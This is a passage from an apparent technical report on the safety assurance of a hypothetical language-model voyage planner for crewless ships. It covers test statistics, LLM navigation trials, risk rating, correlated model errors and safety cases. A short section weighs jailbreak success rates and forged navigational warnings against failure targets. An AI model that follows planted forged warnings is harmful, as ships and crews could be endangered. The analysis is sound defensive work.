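The most interesting runs involved fishing nets. In one, the system received a message that a large area of nets had suddenly appeared to starboard as another ship approached. The fine-tuned model recommended a turn to starboard, in line with the collision regulations. The larger model overrode this and recommended slowing down or stopping, a response nobody had programmed. In another run, with nets ahead and to the right, the larger model overrode the fine-tuned model's recommendation and turned left.

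This supports the idea that a general model can catch mistakes a narrowly trained one makes in unfamiliar situations. A planner trained only on good European voyages might need similar help. But the developers told the system about the nets in words, so the runs do not test whether it could have detected them. The smaller model may not have received the same message, so the larger one may have done better because it had more information, not because it reasoned better. Individual runs also cannot establish how often the larger model would overrule bad advice, or how often it would overrule good advice.

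The developers also compared Navigation-GPT with GPT-4o and with a 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model, a smaller relative of the company's full R1 model. Without the conventional tools, the DeepSeek model miscalculated how close other ships would come and made unnecessary turns. With the tools, it avoided those turns but took an average of 58 seconds to decide, compared with 15 for Navigation-GPT. Two ships approaching each other at 12 knots each would close by about 720 metres in 58 seconds and 185 metres in 15. The DeepSeek model also once placed a ship to starboard when the description it was given placed the ship to port.

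A voyage planner has hours to work, so the difference in speed hardly matters. But the benefit of the tools suggests leaving tide and depth calculations to conventional software, as the invented fleet already does.

Captains reviewed 500 of Navigation-GPT's outputs, but the paper does not give the number they accepted. If they had accepted all 500, and the outputs had been independent, the upper bound on the rate of bad recommendations would have been 3/500, or six in 1,000, by the rule of three. The developers acknowledge that the system cannot plan long routes, so its results apply only indirectly to the invented planner.

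### Other trials in simulation and on the water

*Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?* (Silwal and Dubey, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek on the international collision regulations (COLREGs) in five multi-vessel encounters, giving the models minimal, moderate or detailed information. The study's main strength is that it repeated each condition ten times. All three models made some decisions that did not follow the regulations. ChatGPT and Claude generally avoided collisions, while DeepSeek's results depended on how clear the instructions were.

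Ten trials are enough to reveal a common failure but not a rare one. After ten runs without a collision, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the collision rate, so a model that passes all ten could still collide in one encounter out of four. The approximation 3/n gives a slightly higher bound of 30%.

*CORALL* tested its system on the Imazu problems, a standard set of 22 progressively more complex encounters. It also connected the system to a hardware test rig and measured whether cheap processors could run it fast enough. A standard set makes systems easier to compare and ensures that nobody forgets an important type of encounter. However, it is not a random sample of encounters at sea, and developers can adjust their systems to it because they know its contents. Even if the 22 were a random sample, passing all of them would leave an upper bound of about 13% on the failure rate.

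*Foundation models on the bridge* is unusual in reporting the uncertainty of its results. The researchers showed models 40 harbour scenes, each containing a fire, a person in the water, a flag warning of divers or a sign. Each model had to choose one of several numbered paths through open water or stay in place. At least 11 people rated the options for each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it. The best model, a version of GPT-5, chose an acceptable option in 68% of the scenes, with a 95% interval from 52% to 80%.

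The interval matters when comparing the model's 68% with the 45% that a vessel would have scored by always staying where it was. The interval for that simple rule runs from 31% to 60%, so 40 scenes leave considerable doubt about the size of the model's advantage. The models were also better at describing a scene than at choosing what to do. Some gave sensible general advice, such as to slow down and keep clear, without having noticed the danger, and a supervisor reading that advice would have no reason to doubt it.

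The researchers then made five runs with a real vessel, in which a person raised the alarm, the model chose a manoeuvre and an operator took over. The whole chain worked each time, but the model took about 30 seconds to respond. Five successes give an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate, so the runs show that the equipment can work together but provide almost no evidence of its reliability.

Mission planning is closer to the invented planner's job. *Maritime Mission Planning for Unmanned Surface Vessel using Large Language Model* (Ud Din, Akram and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model because fixed planning methods adapt poorly to changing conditions. The wind-farm planner described earlier calls its language model once per mission and lets it choose only from a fixed list of manoeuvres. This design prevents many kinds of bad output, but it also means that an analyst could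 not learn from testing that planner how often a model misreads a navigational warning, the hazard with the fewest safeguards in the invented fleet.

### Attack rates and failure targets

The rule of three also assumes that nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure. A *jailbreak* is wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and people who write jailbreaks look for the model's weakest point. McDermid, Jia and Habli caution in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that the success rates of such attacks mean little when compared with a target of one dangerous failure in a million hours, unless analysts know the context of use.

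An attack success rate, which is a share of attempts, can't be compared with a failure target, which is a number per hour, unless the analyst knows how often attacks arrive. If one forged navigational warning reaches the planner each year and such attacks succeed 20% of the time, there will be an average of 0.2 successful attacks a year. A target of one failure in a million hours of continuous service allows about 0.009 failures a year, so the attacks alone would exceed it more than 20 times over if each success endangered a ship. The same 20% success rate would do no harm if forged warnings could not reach the planner.

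An attacker can choose how many times to try. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). A low success rate in testing is therefore much less reassuring for attacks than a low error rate is for ordinary errors. However many tests the model passes on genuine warnings, they don't measure how it handles forged ones.

Ordinary failure targets also need converting from a rate per hour to a rate per voyage. If the fleet's voyages last 20 hours on average, one dangerous failure in a million hours is one in 50,000 voyages. Showing by testing alone that the planner meets this target would take about 150,000 independent tests with no dangerous failures.

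At one level, Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for a safety case that keeps the number of incidents below a set limit. McDermid and colleagues object that any number above zero seems highly undesirable for harms as severe as those in the framework. They suggest that the target makes sense if an "incident" is any occasion when a safeguard has to act, since several safeguards would then have to fail before anyone was harmed.

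The fleet could do the same by counting the plans that the route checker rejects. If it rejects about 20 a year, a doubling should be noticeable within a year or so, whereas a doubling in groundings might take decades to detect. However, the checker does not reject a plan when the planner leaves out a wreck, so the count stays low while the ships are in danger.

### Rating risk without frequencies

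The classification society DNV developed the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) for autonomous and remotely controlled ships, under a commission from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). The method avoids failure rates almost entirely. *RBAT Part 3* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024) reports that experts involved in the tool's development considered probabilities unsuitable for *systematic failures*. These result from mistakes in specifying, designing or maintaining a system, such as a missing requirement or a programming error. The fault is often present from the start but stays hidden until particular circumstances expose it, so there is no history of wear or breakdown from which to calculate a rate.

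Analysts using RBAT describe what the ship does and which person or program controls each function. They then use guide words similar to STPA's to find unsafe conditions, and give each resulting scenario three ratings.

| Rating | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How often the circumstances needed for an accident are present, such as shallow water or nearby ships | Low (under 1% of operating time), medium (1% to 10%) or high (over 10%) |
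| Severity | The worst credible outcome if no safeguard works | Five levels, from negligible (one minor injury) to catastrophic (more than one death) |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | How many independent safeguards could prevent the accident, whatever caused the unsafe condition | Six levels, from low to extremely high |

The severity rating takes operating limits into account. In one of the method's examples, a speed limit of five knots in port means that hitting another ship is expected to cause injuries rather than deaths. The limit does not protect people in a rowing boat, so hitting one is still rated catastrophic, even though it is less common.

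The third rating has the most influence on the estimated risk. Fault detection built into the system that has failed receives a moderate rating at best, because a software error may disable the detection as well. One independent safeguard raises the rating to medium, two to high, three to very high and four to extremely high. Analysts look up the three ratings in a matrix to find whether the risk is low, medium or high. The operator must reduce a high risk whatever the cost, and a medium risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

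Kvinnesland and colleagues apply the method to a ship that has no valid voyage plan and could run aground. They list three safeguards: the navigation system stops or turns the ship when a separate system detects shallow water; an operator ashore notices the danger on a camera or radar; and an alarm from the electronic chart prompts the operator to act. They count only two, because the first and third might fail from the same cause. They then rate the safeguards as high and the risk as medium. They also assume that errors cannot spread from the planning system to the navigation system, and they record this assumption so that someone will check it.

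A missing plan is easier to handle than a bad plan that looks good. Suppose a ship in the invented fleet passes over a newly reported wreck on fewer than one voyage in 100, so exposure is low. Severity is high on any scale, since the ship could sink or spill its fuel. Under RBAT, a safeguard does not count if it depends on the part that has already failed. The route checker and the supervisor both rely on the planner's list of warnings, so neither counts, and, as the STPA showed, nothing aboard would prevent the accident. The rating for safeguards stays at the bottom of the scale until the route checker gets its warnings from an independent source.

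### Weighing the two approaches

RBAT's case against probabilities is only partly convincing for a language model. A systematic fault still causes failures at some rate. If the planner always misreads one date format, it will fail whenever that format arrives, and a random sample of real orders can measure how often that happens. But it is hard to know whether future orders will resemble the sample. Next year a foreign hydrographic office may introduce a format that the tests didn't include. RBAT's advantage is that an independent safeguard can still work when the tests have missed the cause of the failure.

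The drawback is that RBAT does not account for how good the planner is. A planner that produces an unsafe plan in one case out of 10 gets the same rating as one that does so in one out of 10,000. For the fleet, that is the difference between 200 unsafe plans a year and one every five years. The method also gives most safeguards equal credit, although it allows extra credit for some that meet a recognised standard. A safeguard counts only if the analysts are confident that it would work, and a team that has spent two years building a route checker may be overconfident in it.

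Kvinnesland and colleagues allow analysts to use a conventional matrix of frequency and severity when the initial failure is unrelated to software control. Applying it to the planner anyway shows why their main method leaves out frequencies. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound for the fleet is two unsafe plans a year. That rate falls into the matrix's most frequent category, where every outcome worse than negligible is a high risk. For an outcome that could kill one person, the risk drops to medium only when the frequency is below once in 100 years. Showing that by testing alone would take about 600,000 tests without a failure.

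A company that relied only on such a matrix would have to either give up or invent lower estimates. It makes more sense to use RBAT's ratings to decide whether enough independent safeguards protect the ship from a bad plan, and to use tests to set a minimum standard for the planner and compare its versions. Tests can also check the analysts' confidence in a safeguard. If the developer plants 300 errors that the route checker is supposed to catch and the checker misses 30, it should not get full credit.

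For medium risks, RBAT suggests comparing the scenario with the same unsafe condition on a ship with a normal crew, and accepting the risk if the two are equivalent. This fits the MASS Code's standard of a conventional ship. The fleet could test for equivalence by giving navigators and the planner the same 300 orders with planted wrecks. If the navigators missed three and the planner missed none, the upper bound on the planner's failure rate would still be 1%, the same as the navigators' observed rate.

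## Choosing controls that do not fail together

After 3,000 clean tests, the invented planner could still be producing two unsafe plans a year. More testing would lower that figure only slowly, so the fleet needs other controls that stop an unsafe plan or limit the harm it does. These controls have to keep working in the situations where the planner fails.

### Outside checks, human review and changes to the model

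A guard over a machine's blade is better than a sign telling workers to keep their hands clear, because the guard works whether or not anyone reads the sign. McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli have proposed a similar ranking of controls for machine learning. Its five levels begin with conventional checks outside the model and end with hybrid measures, which combine different kinds of control. Between these, human review ranks above changes to the model itself.

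How well an outside check works depends on the application, as the drone and sepsis cases show. Ordinary software can measure a drone's position and compare it with a boundary or an obstacle, whatever route the model has chosen. Doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are much harder to check. Researchers have trained models to recommend them, but the best treatment is still unclear, so nobody can write a program that reliably recognises a wrong dose. A program could flag a sudden large change in dose, but it could not tell whether the patient needed one. The remaining options are to have a doctor review the doses and to modify the model so that it is less likely to recommend abrupt changes.

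A voyage plan raises both kinds of question. Software can calculate the depth of water along a route, so an outside check works well for depth. The distance a crewless ship should keep from a fishing fleet at dawn is closer to the sepsis case, because two good navigators might give different answers.

McDermid and colleagues doubt that human review should rank above changes to the model. Their doubt seems justified for the fleet. If retraining halves the planner's rate of unsafe plans, the improvement applies to all 2,000 plans a year, including any that arrive at three in the morning, when a tired supervisor may add very little. But retraining mostly removes errors that somebody has already thought of, while a navigator sometimes notices a problem that nobody foresaw. The operator probably needs both, and should use test results rather than a ranking to decide how much to rely on each.

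### Five controls for the invented fleet

| Control | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Depth check by conventional software | A route that is too shallow at the planned time | Anything missing from the chart, such as a new wreck |
| Warnings taken directly from the issuing offices | A plan that ignores a reported wreck or closure | A danger that nobody has reported |
| Limits on what the model may output | Invented channels, anchorages and warnings | A bad choice among the permitted options |
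| Approval by the supervisor | A plan that is odd in a way no rule covers | An error that does not show in what the supervisor sees |
| Fallback state | Harm after somebody or something has detected a failure | A danger that nobody has detected |

The route checker already tests depth. It could also calculate how long the ship would take to reach a safe stopping place from each point on the route. In the scenario with the invented anchorage, the supervisor could rely only on the model's explanation. A list of approved stopping places and a simple distance calculation would have exposed the mistake.

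Supplying the warnings independently takes more work, because the route checker cannot read free text. Other conventional software can read the warnings that follow a standard format, and a person can enter the rest. Using a second language model instead of a person would be cheaper, but whether that is safe depends on how often the two models misread the same notice.

A fallback state helps only if something triggers it. A ship that loses its connection to shore can detect the loss and stop by itself, provided that the software that does this runs aboard and does not depend on the planner. Nothing triggers a stop when a ship is heading for a wreck that is missing from every list. The fallback state therefore protects the fleet well against lost connections but hardly at all against a bad plan that appears sound.

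### Letting a model choose from a fixed set of options

*Foundation models on the bridge* (December 2025) tests "Semantic Lookout", a system that shows how far a model's output can be limited. The system is meant for the time between an alert and a human operator taking control. Conventional collision-avoidance software can steer around an object without recognising that a flag on a buoy means divers are in the water. To recognise such meanings, Semantic Lookout uses general vision-language models, which accept both images and text, without fine-tuning them for maritime use.

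After an alert, an image-recognition program identifies the water in a single camera picture. Other software draws straight paths ahead of the vessel, discards any that leave the water or pass too close to its edge, and numbers up to 15 of the rest. The model receives the picture with the numbered paths and must return one number, with zero meaning "hold position", and a few words describing the scene. The vessel then follows the chosen path at one knot. The operator can override it with a joystick at any time, and the system cannot change the voyage plan. If the model's response arrives too late or in the wrong format, or if no path remains after the software discards the unsafe ones, the vessel holds position.

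Ten of the study's 40 harbour scenes showed fires and ten showed signs. The researchers added both with an AI image editor, which may have made them easier to spot. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 out of 1 for understanding the scenes and took 5.7 seconds on average. GPT-5 at its most thorough setting scored 0.87 and took 59 seconds. Forty scenes are too few to show that the difference in score is real. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 35 metres in 5.7 seconds and 365 metres in 59, so the faster model looks like the better choice. Newer models have since surpassed both and may well improve on these figures.

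The models handled some hazards much worse than others. The worst quarter of all their answers included 64% of those about diver flags and only 1% of those about fires. The filter cannot prevent the errors about diver flags, because it guarantees only that a path is on water, and people may be swimming there. A limit on outputs prevents only the errors that its designers can express as a rule.

In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, the selected paths had taken the vessel an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire after a minute, whereas keeping its course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer. A few good results raised the 3.5-metre average considerably, since the change ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres farther.

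For the sea trial, the team used a small research vessel in a sheltered harbour and a real diver flag. In the run they describe in detail, the model recognised the flag, warned of possible divers, and chose a slow path up the middle of the channel. An operator ashore then took over and docked the vessel. Across the five runs, operators wanted the screen to always show who was in control, and they preferred a few words to a paragraph. That preference matters for the voyage planner, whose explanations could easily grow longer as the model improves.

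The fleet could limit its planner in a similar way. Navigators would approve a network of route segments with known depths and stopping places, and the planner would choose a sequence of segments and the times for each. This would stop the planner from inventing a channel, but it could still choose a segment that a new warning had closed, and on some days the safest route might lie outside the network. The planner therefore needs a way to report that none of the options is safe, like the zero in Semantic Lookout.

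### What a supervisor can catch

The MASS Code requires a human master to approve every plan, so the fleet will have this control wherever it ranks in the hierarchy. Human approval is easy to overrate. If one plan in 1,000 is unsafe and a supervisor reads 500 a year, they will see an unsafe one about once every two years, and every plan they read in between will give them more reason to trust the planner.

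Most of the evidence on supervisors at sea concerns taking control of a vessel, which is more urgent than approving a plan. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites early experiments with highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that operators would need more than 20 seconds to take over even in simplified situations. On conventional merchant ships, surveys suggest that it can take minutes to reach the controls and understand the situation. The controlled study mentioned earlier found that operators do worse with three vessels than with one. The researchers know of no published demonstration that one person can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions.

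The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies of autonomous ships, found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. It distinguishes operators who monitor incoming information and decide when to step in from those who wait until the system asks for help. A supervisor who only approves plans is much like an operator who waits. When a new wreck forces a change of plan at sea, the supervisor has to work out what is happening and judge a new route while the ship keeps moving.

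Nobody seems to have measured a miss rate for plan approval, and these findings suggest that a single rate would be misleading. A supervisor might catch nine out of ten unsafe plans on a quiet afternoon, but only half of them when three ships are waiting and the tide limits the time for review. The operator can partly control this by capping the number of ships per supervisor, setting a minimum review time, and replacing the general question "is this plan safe?" with specific ones, such as whether the least depth on the checker's own display matches the figure in the explanation.

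### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Engineers usually protect a system with *redundancy*, where more than one part can do a job, and *diversity*, where the parts work differently, but both can fail to protect it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* defines a common-mode failure as systems failing in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. In a common-cause failure, one underlying problem, such as a flood, makes several things fail together, though not necessarily in the same way. For example, a power cut that stops the planner and the route checker before departure is a common-cause failure that keeps the ship in port. The ship would still sail after a common-mode failure in which both accepted the same wrong date for a closure.

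Suppose the planner produces two unsafe plans a year, the route checker misses 5% of them, and the supervisor misses 20% of what the checker lets through. If these errors are independent, the number of unsafe plans that the supervisor approves is

2 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years.

Now suppose that 30% of the unsafe plans have a cause that also blinds the checker. It misses all of those and 5% of the others:

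2 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) × 0.20 = 0.134 a year, or about one in seven and a half years.

The 30% is invented, but the calculation shows where an improvement would have the most effect.

| Situation | Unsafe plans approved per year | One every |
|---|---:|---:|
| All errors independent | 0.02 | 50 years |
| 30% of unsafe plans blind the checker | 0.134 | 7.5 years |
| The same, but the checker misses only 1% of the others | 0.123 | 8 years |
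| 10% of unsafe plans blind the checker, which misses 5% of the others | 0.058 | 17 years |
| 30% of unsafe plans blind both the checker and the supervisor | 0.614 | 1.6 years |

Making the checker five times better at the errors it can already detect gains the fleet about eight months, while reducing the shared cause from 30% to 10% gains nearly ten years. The engineers responsible for the checker may well prefer the first option, because they can measure their progress on planted errors.

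The bottom row is closest to the fleet's original design, in which the checker and the supervisor both took their warnings from the planner's list. Few operators would accept an approved unsafe plan about every 19 months, even though such plans do not always cause accidents. Ships can cross the wreck safely at high tide, for example.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers had proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the majority answer wins. If the versions fail independently, three fairly reliable programs can make one highly reliable system. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, tested whether separately written programs do fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they describe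 how 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted, and then ran on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, such as boundary cases. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

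*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 of the million main tests, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but when the points form a long, thin triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

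Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three. The average fell from 387 failures per million to 131, and the worst result fell from 10,469 for a single program to 419 for a group. Voting removed errors unique to one program but apparently not the shared error, since two programs with the same mistake outvote a correct one. For the fleet, this means a second planner would catch some errors, but the operator should not multiply the two planners' error rates together.

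Some systems that Knight and Leveson mention use two programs more cautiously. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. In railway signalling around Gothenburg, the lights turned red if the outputs of two programs differed. The fleet could do the same by having two systems read each warning and sending the warning to a person if their outputs differ. This avoids deciding which system is right, but it does not detect an error that both of them make.

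### How often language models make the same mistakes

Measurements so far suggest that language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

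The previous section's correction for related tests also works for related models if n and m are both the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent models. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

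Newer models do not seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. By the same formula, they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make accurate models appear to err together.

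Suppose the fleet used two models that each misread 1% of the positions in navigational warnings. If their errors were independent, the second model would misread only 1 in 100 of the positions that the first had misread. With a correlation of 0.56, it would misread about 56 in 100. Comparing the two outputs would catch the error if the models gave different wrong positions, but not if both read 50°30' as 50.30 degrees. None of these studies used navigational warnings, so the operator would have to measure how often the models' errors overlap on real ones.

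A checker fine-tuned from the planner's own base model would be the cheapest to build, but it is a poor choice. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two copies of one base model that had gone through the same fine-tuning with different random starting points. The average between different models in that comparison was 0.24, and the correlation between the leading models and smaller open ones was only 0.07. Combining the leading and smaller models gave more independent judgements, but the majority vote of the combined group was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone. If the operator uses the checker only to refer disagreements to a person, a weaker model is acceptable as long as the false alarms don't overwhelm that person.

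It is unclear whether fine-tuning makes models' errors more alike. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the same task, the average correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But the training hardly changed their accuracy, so the result may not apply to a planner and a checker that have both learned from the same thousands of passage plans. If those plans all leave out distant warnings, the planner could learn to leave them out too, and the checker could learn to accept plans without them.

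An early method also compares models without access to their weights. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and used a compression program to measure how many patterns two models' answers shared. Such programs store a repeated pattern once, so two similar texts take up less space together than two different ones. After a correction for the mix of characters in the texts, the most dissimilar pairs of models had about half as much shared failure on separate tests as the most similar pairs, but they still failed together more often than chance would predict. An operator could use the method to discard the worst candidates for a second reader, but not to prove that the remaining ones are independent.

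The same problem affects tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. In the Semantic Lookout study, a version of GPT-5 graded the scene descriptions, and OpenAI's models scored highest. The effect was probably small there because the judge had a human-written reference answer and was not told which model it was grading. It could be larger when a developer has one model grade another's voyage plans without these protections.

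*JuryProbe* (2026) addresses cases where every model on a panel accepts the same false statement. It uses signs of correlated error to decide when a panel's approval is too risky to trust, and checks those cases against source documents. For a voyage plan, these are the charts and the original notices, and consulting them directly will usually be more useful than asking another model.

### Looking for shared causes

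Analysts can start by listing everything each control depends on: its data, its software, its network connection, the people who maintain it and, for a model, its base model and training examples. Anything listed under two controls could cause both to fail. In the fleet, the route checker and the ship's own navigation system might use the same electronic chart. If a survey error puts a bank in the wrong place on that chart, the checker passes the route and the ship follows it with no warning until the echo sounder shows less water than expected. The echo sounder gives little notice, but it is a valuable control because it measures depth without using the chart.

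The written list will miss some connections, so the developer should also introduce faults on purpose. For example, the developer can remove a warning from the incoming data, or shift a wreck's position in it by a mile, and record which controls react. If none do, all the controls depend on that data.

Real errors are even more informative than planted ones. Suppose the developer has kept 30 unsafe plans from earlier versions of the planner. If the checker misses 5% of unsafe plans, regardless of what made them unsafe, it should miss one or two of these. If 30% of them have a cause that also makes the checker fail, it will miss about ten. Tests with planted errors might never reveal this, because engineers tend to plant the errors they built the checker to find.

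Tests like these can expose a shared cause of failure, but they cannot show that none exists. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in software that must almost never fail. By the rule of three, showing that the planner and the checker fail together on fewer than one order in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a joint failure. The operator therefore has to rely partly on the design. If the checker uses official data that the planner does not use, and calculates its answer instead of relying on a trained model, an engineer can at least list the few things that could still make both fail.

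## Writing the safety case and repeating the analysis after changes

The maritime authority that has to approve the invented fleet did not attend the HAZOP or watch the tests. Given only a worksheet and 3,000 test results, its staff would have to work out for themselves why these meant the ships were safe. The operator therefore writes a safety case that gives each claim, the evidence for it and the reason the evidence is enough, so that the authority can identify the exact step it doubts.

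Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, according to Habli and colleagues' paper on the BIG argument. Regulators began to set goals and let developers and operators decide how to meet them, which suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a version for advanced AI in which reviewers assume a system is unsafe unless the developer convinces them otherwise, so a missing test counts against the developer.

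Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft highlighted the danger of safety cases becoming paperwork that does little for safety.

### The four parts of the BIG argument

BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument has separate modules for ethics, the whole system, a model with a specific purpose and a general-purpose model. An optional link connects the last two when developers build the specific model on the general one. The fleet needs that link because its planner is a fine-tuned base model.

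The ethics module covers who benefits and who bears the risk. In the fleet's case, the operator saves the cost of a crew, while people on fishing boats face a new danger and may gain nothing. Habli and colleagues want developers to eliminate arrangements in which one group bears risk without any benefit. The operator could respond by routing ships well clear of fishing grounds and paying for the extra fuel.

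The system module contains the argument that the ship is safe both within its operational envelope and when it leaves that envelope. The planner's module contains the argument that the planner meets the requirements derived from the ship's hazards. Habli and colleagues illustrate the link between hazards and requirements with the sepsis model mentioned earlier. Sudden large changes in the dose of one drug can harm patients, and the model recommended them in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers altered the model's inputs and penalised such changes in training, which reduced the figure to 8%. A reviewer can trace the argument from the hazard to the change in training and then to the test result.

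The general-purpose module in the published argument covers capabilities with unacceptable outcomes, such as helping someone build a weapon. The safety case for a voyage planner needs a narrower claim about weaknesses that could endanger a ship.

| Module | Claim for the fleet | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Nobody bears an unfair share of the risk. | Agreements with fishing crews and ports; routes clear of fishing grounds | Navigators disagree about how far clear a route should be. |
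| System | The controls stop an unsafe plan before it harms anyone. | HAZOP, STPA, planted faults, and old unsafe plans rerun through the route checker | Tests cannot rule out a shared cause of failure. |
| Planner | Fewer than one plan in 1,000 is unsafe. | Audit of the training data, item-by-item comparison with the base model, and 3,000 clean tests on a random sample of orders | Future orders may differ from the sample. |
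| Base model | The developer knows which of its weaknesses could lead to the five hazards. | System card, the provider's answers to questions, and published studies | Nobody can show that the list of weaknesses is complete. |

The claim about the base model is the weakest because few published studies concern navigation and the provider may not disclose its own results. Habli and colleagues also warn that safety arguments for general models are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny. The operator should therefore write the case so that it still holds if the base model has an unknown weakness. The case then depends more on the system module, especially its claim that the planner and the checks on it rarely fail together.

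The developer can revise one module of the safety case without revising the others only if the claims that connect them are specific enough. Suppose a retrained planner still produces one unsafe plan in 1,000, but most of its errors are now misplaced wrecks instead of shallow routes. The planner's claim still holds, but the system claim may not, because the route checker catches shallow routes well and misplaced wrecks poorly. The planner's module should therefore state the rate of each kind of error as well as the total.

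A reviewer may also accept every test result but doubt that the analysts found all the hazards. The BIG argument addresses such doubt by attaching a separate *confidence argument* to the step in question. For the fleet, this would record who took part in the HAZOP, which situations they considered and how they updated the list of hazards.

### What AMLAS asks for

For the planner's module, the BIG argument relies on AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe in six stages. Their running example is software that recognises road signs. For the voyage planner, the stages would work like this:

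1. **Scope:** describe the planner's task and how it could contribute to each hazard.
2. **Requirements:** turn "the ship must not hit a wreck" into something testable, such as "the planner lists every warning it receives, with the right position".
3. **Data:** show that the training and test examples are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.
4. **Learning:** justify the choice of model and how the developer trained it.
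5. **Verification:** test the model on inputs that were not in its training data.
6. **Deployment:** check that the planner still meets its requirements when it is connected to the real data feeds and the route checker.

Developers often have to go back a stage. For example, if verification shows that the planner drops warnings from long lists, they may need to add long lists to the training data and retrain the planner. The full process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied it to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians.

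Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models trained in advance on labelled examples, and say they are concerned with traditional machine learning, not large language models. Part of AMLAS still applies to the planner, because fine-tuning on pairs of orders and plans is a form of learning from labelled examples. The developer can audit those pairs as the data stage requires.

The difficulties come from the base model. Most of what the planner can do comes from training data the developer has never seen, so the developer cannot show that this data was accurate or complete. If the developer uses a published passage plan for verification, the base model may already have learned that plan, and only the provider could check. A voyage can also have many acceptable plans, whereas a road sign has one correct label, so the developer needs rules for judging a plan instead of an answer key.

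AMLAS fits less well if the developer rewards the planner for plans that pass the route checker, because that is reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) reports that AMLAS does not directly apply to reinforcement learning, and adapts the method using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, consider AMLAS not yet suited to the highest levels of assurance, which they think autonomous ships need.

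AMLAS is still a sensible checklist for the fine-tuning, but the developer has to add what it leaves out, most importantly a comparison of the planner with its base model.

### Arguing the case against approval

People who write a safety case have usually spent months collecting reasons to believe that the system is safe. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose that an independent team write a *risk case* against the system, and that regulators read it alongside the safety case, as if the system were on trial. The proposal responds to Leveson's complaint that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that reviewers may not notice. Clymer and colleagues want the risk case to get at least as much expert effort as the safety case, and would also like several rounds of argument, with discussion in person.

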